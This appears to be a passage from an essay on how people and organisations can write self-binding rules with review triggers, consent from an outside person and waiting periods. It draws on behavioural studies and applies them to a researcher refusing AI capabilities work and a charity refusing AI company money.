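Exposure changes a decision only if someone who objects has power over the people making it. In 2018, Google's employees knew about Project Maven and pressured the company until it left the project. In 2025, the press reported almost immediately that Google had dropped its weapons pledge, but Google kept its new principles. Even a perfect public record would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, because the company did so openly.

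A log may still discourage some loosening of the rules, since a manager who has to write down a reason may realise it is a poor one. But it can also put more open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic attracts detailed criticism partly because it publishes enough for critics to work with, and a company that publishes little avoids this. Legal duties reduce that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish the same minimum.

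California's deadline also comes after the change, so a company can loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its justification four weeks later. If companies had to publish a proposed loosening 30 days before it took effect, employees, customers and officials could object while the old rule was still in force, though companies could still go ahead despite the objections.

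## How can a person or a small organisation write such a clause?

A researcher who has resolved not to help make AI models more capable can drop that rule at any time, and no law requires them to publish a justification. A charity with four staff that refuses money from AI companies is hardly more constrained. Nobody outside enforces these rules, so the people who make them have to arrange their own enforcement. They can go wrong by abandoning a rule as soon as it requires them to give something up, or by keeping it after it has stopped making sense.

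### Giving way too easily

Smokers who want to quit often make the first error. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a *commitment contract*, in which people stake something of their own on keeping a resolution. They recruited 2,000 smokers in the Philippines, and a local bank offered the contract to 781 of them, picked at random. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months, usually to a collector who visited every week, and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity. On average, they staked about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

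Only 83 people signed, and 54 of them failed the test. Even so, the offer seems to have helped. Six months later, when no money was at stake, the bank ran surprise tests. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had received only basic information. The range depends on what one assumes about the 839 smokers who didn't take the test.

The people who signed were keener to quit. About 74% expected to stop smoking within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. The main comparison covers everyone who was offered the contract, whether or not they signed, so this difference doesn't bias it. But it does mean that a contract may do little for someone who doesn't want to be bound.

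A gain of 3.4 points among 781 people is about 27 extra non-smokers, yet only 21 of the signers passed the later test, and some of them would have quit anyway. Either the offer encouraged people to quit even though they turned it down, or luck inflated the result. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for both explanations. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

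The trial can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the weekly visits. The visits look more useful for a researcher with a rule about employers, because losing a fifth of a month's income would do little to deter them from taking a job that doubles their salary. A third group of smokers received pocket-sized pictures of what smoking does to the body, which had no clear effect. A rule pinned above a desk may not do much either, though the trial was too small to establish that the contract worked better than the pictures.

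### Holding on too long

In the classic experiment on the opposite error, published in 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked people to play a company's finance chief and divide money between two parts of the business, one of which had done badly since an earlier investment. People who had chosen the failing part gave it far more than people who read that someone else had chosen it. This is *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for it. A researcher who has turned down three good jobs because of a rule has a similar motive to believe the rule is right.

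The effect is well known but has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no sign of it. Their participants gave more to whichever part of the business was doing better. The repeat left out a step in which Staw's participants justified their first choice in writing, which may have affected the result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

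People may also persist because others reward them for it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three experiments with 3,888 people and concluded that decision-makers who stick with a course despite poor prospects are trusted more. Announcing a rule publicly therefore makes it harder to abandon, whether the reason for abandoning it is good or bad.

For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) set up a website where people struggling with a choice, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner, could toss a virtual coin. He collected 22,511 usable tosses. On important questions, people whose toss came up in favour of a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make it, and six months later they were also happier on average.

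To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share of people who changed. On a ten-point scale, dividing about 0.24 by 0.112 gives a gain of roughly 2.2 points for each person swayed by the coin. This division magnifies any error in the happiness difference about ninefold. If "heads" cheered people up by a tenth of a point for some other reason, nearly a whole point of the gain would be spurious. The estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points, which is too large to take at face value.

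The participants were also unusual. Most came through publicity connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were willing to let a coin influence a hard choice, and many never answered the six-month survey. The result suggests that people who are torn about a major change tend to wait too long. That is a reason to hold reviews at which loosening a rule is a real possibility, but a much weaker reason to accept a job offer, because a recruiter, unlike a coin, has a stake in the decision.

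### Planning to act and planning to think

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has spent decades studying *if-then plans*, which tie a response to a situation, such as "if a recruiter calls, I will ask for a month to think". In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that these plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations. Later results are more mixed. In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer reviewed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations. In a 2018 experiment, Carrera and colleagues had gym members plan their visits, and attendance barely changed.

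The wording of the "then" part matters. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes an experiment from 2007 in which people took a quiz using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to switch strategy after disappointing feedback, while others planned to think about how the strategy had been going. After a poor overall score, the first group switched even when their recent answers had been improving. The second group was less willing to switch in that case. A trigger that changes a rule automatically works like the first plan, and one that opens a review works like the second.

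Doerflinger and colleagues then tested a vaguer plan, to "deliberate thoroughly" when things looked bad. In three experiments, it made people less likely to stick with a failing choice. The first had only 83 participants and used Staw's scenario, so the doubts about that scenario apply to it too. The other two used a card game with real rewards.

Setting a target beforehand may also help. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to stop people from putting more money into failing projects. One of the three most effective was to set a minimum result in advance and change course if the project fell short of it. Another was to judge people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a 2021 replication failed to reproduce that second effect, so the finding on targets may be no more reliable.

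*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) gives conditional support to the idea that someone other than the original decision-maker should decide whether to continue a course of action. The study asked 123 employees of an engineering firm to imagine that it had spent $60,000 pursuing a sale that a competitor would probably win, and to decide whether to risk another $40,000. Half read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had.

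### A clause for one researcher

Suppose a researcher wants a rule about which work to refuse. Ruth is a former colleague who understands the field, has no job at an AI company and isn't looking for one. Daniel is a friend in a similar position. The researcher writes:

1. *Rule.* I will not take a job or paid project whose main purpose is to make frontier AI models more capable.
2. *Purpose.* I don't want to speed up the development of models that nobody can reliably control. The rule has to withstand high pay and the example of friends who have already joined.
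3. *Reasons to consider loosening.* Either of these opens a review: (a) a law in force where the employer trains its models requires outside tests before release and lets a regulator block a release; or (b) outside evaluators have found, in two reports at least six months apart, that the employer kept its own safety rules.
4. *Reason to tighten.* If an employer moves safety staff to capability work against their wishes, I will refuse safety jobs there too, from that day until the next review.
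5. *Review.* I will reread this with Ruth every 1 March and 1 September. If we miss a review, the rule stands.
6. *Consent.* Ruth must agree in writing to any loosening, to any change to this clause, and to any doubtful reading that would let me take a job. If she can't answer within two weeks, Daniel decides. Silence means no.
7. *Waiting period.* A loosening takes effect 30 days after I send Ruth my reasons. Until then, I won't accept an offer that depends on it.
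8. *Emergencies.* If my help could reduce a serious harm that is likely within days, I may give it for up to 14 days, for expenses only. I will tell Ruth within a day. Only she can allow a second exception in the same year.
9. *Log.* I will keep a dated note of every offer, review, exception and change, with my reasons, and send Ruth a copy.

The statement of purpose names the pressures that should not count as reasons, following Holton's account of resolutions. It also gives Ruth something to reason from when the other items don't cover a case. The reasons for loosening are events that the researcher can't bring about alone, so wanting a particular job doesn't make them more likely.

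Ruth matters because she won't receive the salary. In Levitt's study, after two months, the coin had shifted decisions by 31 percentage points among people who had named a friend to confirm what they did, compared with 21 among everyone else. But people chose whether to name a friend, so those who did may have been more committed from the start.

The thirty-day wait is a guess. The best-known evidence on waiting periods comes from gun sales, a very different setting. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that making American buyers wait a few days cut gun homicides by about 17%. Anger fades faster than the appeal of a better job, so a researcher needs longer than a few days. But a six-month wait would rule out almost any offer, and the researcher would soon look for ways around it.

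Like a company's emergency waiver, the researcher's exception ends automatically, which matters more if they are enjoying the work. The bank in the Philippines similarly gave clients a week's grace to take their test, and three more weeks if they had a good reason, such as working in another town. Limiting the researcher's pay to expenses also prevents them from making a living from repeated emergencies.

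### A foreseen trigger is met

On 10 January, a country where several AI companies train their models brings a suitable law into force. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether this justifies reopening the rule, and writes to Ruth on 12 January to propose dropping the rule for companies in that country.

Ruth reads the law and finds that each company chooses and pays its own tester, as the factories in Gujarat did before the audit experiment. The trigger has formally been met, but the tests may be worth little. She agrees only to a one-year project at a company where a regulator appoints the testers, starting no earlier than 11 February. An automatic trigger would have allowed every such job a month earlier.

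The clause specified when to look and who had to agree. The researcher and Ruth couldn't have decided in advance whether this law was good enough, because they hadn't seen it yet.

### A tempting offer arrives

In April, a company offers the researcher twice their current salary and wants an answer in two weeks. No trigger has been met, and the waiting period is longer than the deadline, so the researcher can't loosen the rule in time and has to refuse, unless the company will wait and Ruth agrees. The clause helps most in a case like this, because the researcher doesn't have to talk themselves out of the offer every evening for two weeks.

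The clause's weak point is the phrase "main purpose". The recruiter says the job is mostly about making models more reliable, which might make them safer and would certainly make them easier to sell. A researcher who wants the job will find it convincing to describe the main purpose as safety. Under the clause, Ruth decides when the reading is in doubt, and she should see the recruiter's letter and the job description, not just the researcher's summary.

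The rule may have made the researcher turn down the one job in which they could have prevented a disaster. If the offer revealed something new, such as a safety programme the company had never made public, that belongs in the log for the September review, but the size of the salary does not.

### Something nobody foresaw

In June, a frontier AI company buys the small laboratory where the researcher already works. The researcher hasn't taken a new job, so the rule as written doesn't apply. There is no emergency either. But if the new owner has the laboratory work on making models more capable, the researcher will be doing what the rule was meant to prevent.

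This decision requires judgment, because the clause allows more than one answer. The researcher and Ruth might agree that staying is acceptable for 90 days, on existing safety projects only, and write down the date on which they will decide again. Someone else could reasonably resign at once, or stay because they conclude that a careful person inside the laboratory does more good than a replacement would. The clause's purpose does, however, rule out staying because the pay has gone up.

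The takeover also exposes a flaw in the drafting. The waiting period only makes sense if the researcher can safely do nothing for 30 days, but here doing nothing means working for the new owner. At the next review, the researcher could add that if someone else's decision puts them in conflict with the rule, they may continue existing work for 30 days while they and Ruth decide.

### A charity that refuses AI company money

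A small charity can use most of the same clause, but it first has to define its terms. A rule against "AI company money" might cover only grants from the companies, or also gifts from their employees and from foundations that hold their shares. If the charity leaves this open, it will probably settle the question only when it is offered a large donation.

If the charity refuses such money so that it can criticise the companies freely, a funding gap is a poor reason to loosen the rule, because a charity that badly needs the money is least able to risk offending the donor. A better reason would be the creation of a common fund, paid into by several companies and distributed by an independent body, from which no company could withhold its share to keep it from a critic. The charity could tighten the rule if a donor asked to see a report before publication.

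The person who must agree to loosen the rule could be a former trustee or the head of another charity, but should not be the fundraiser or a director whose salary depends on the grant. The emergency exception needs more care than the researcher's, because the effects of accepting money outlast the permission to accept it. A charity that hires two people with a one-off grant will want another grant next year. The charity could limit the exception to loans or to one-off costs, such as repairs after a flood.

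### Is this too much for one person?

Nine items is a lot for a private resolution, and most people would stop keeping the log by the summer. People who lose interest in a resolution also lose interest in the arrangements that support it. In the smokers' trial, clients who went on to fail their test had made about seven deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, and by the halfway point only about one in ten of those who failed was still paying in.

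The clause doesn't enforce itself either, so the researcher can still stop answering Ruth's emails and take the job. But with the clause in place, they would have to do so knowingly, and someone would notice. The clause isn't worth the effort for a rule that is easy to keep or a decision that is easy to reverse. It makes most sense for someone who expects good offers and has already talked themselves out of a similar rule.

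The parts most worth keeping are the purpose, the other person, the wait and the review date. The researcher can work out the triggers with Ruth when they meet, and their emails will serve as a log. The shortest version worth having fits in a message:

"I won't take paid work whose main purpose is to make frontier AI models more capable, because nobody can reliably control them yet. I'll relax this only if you agree in writing, and then only after 30 days. Can we talk about it every 1 March?"
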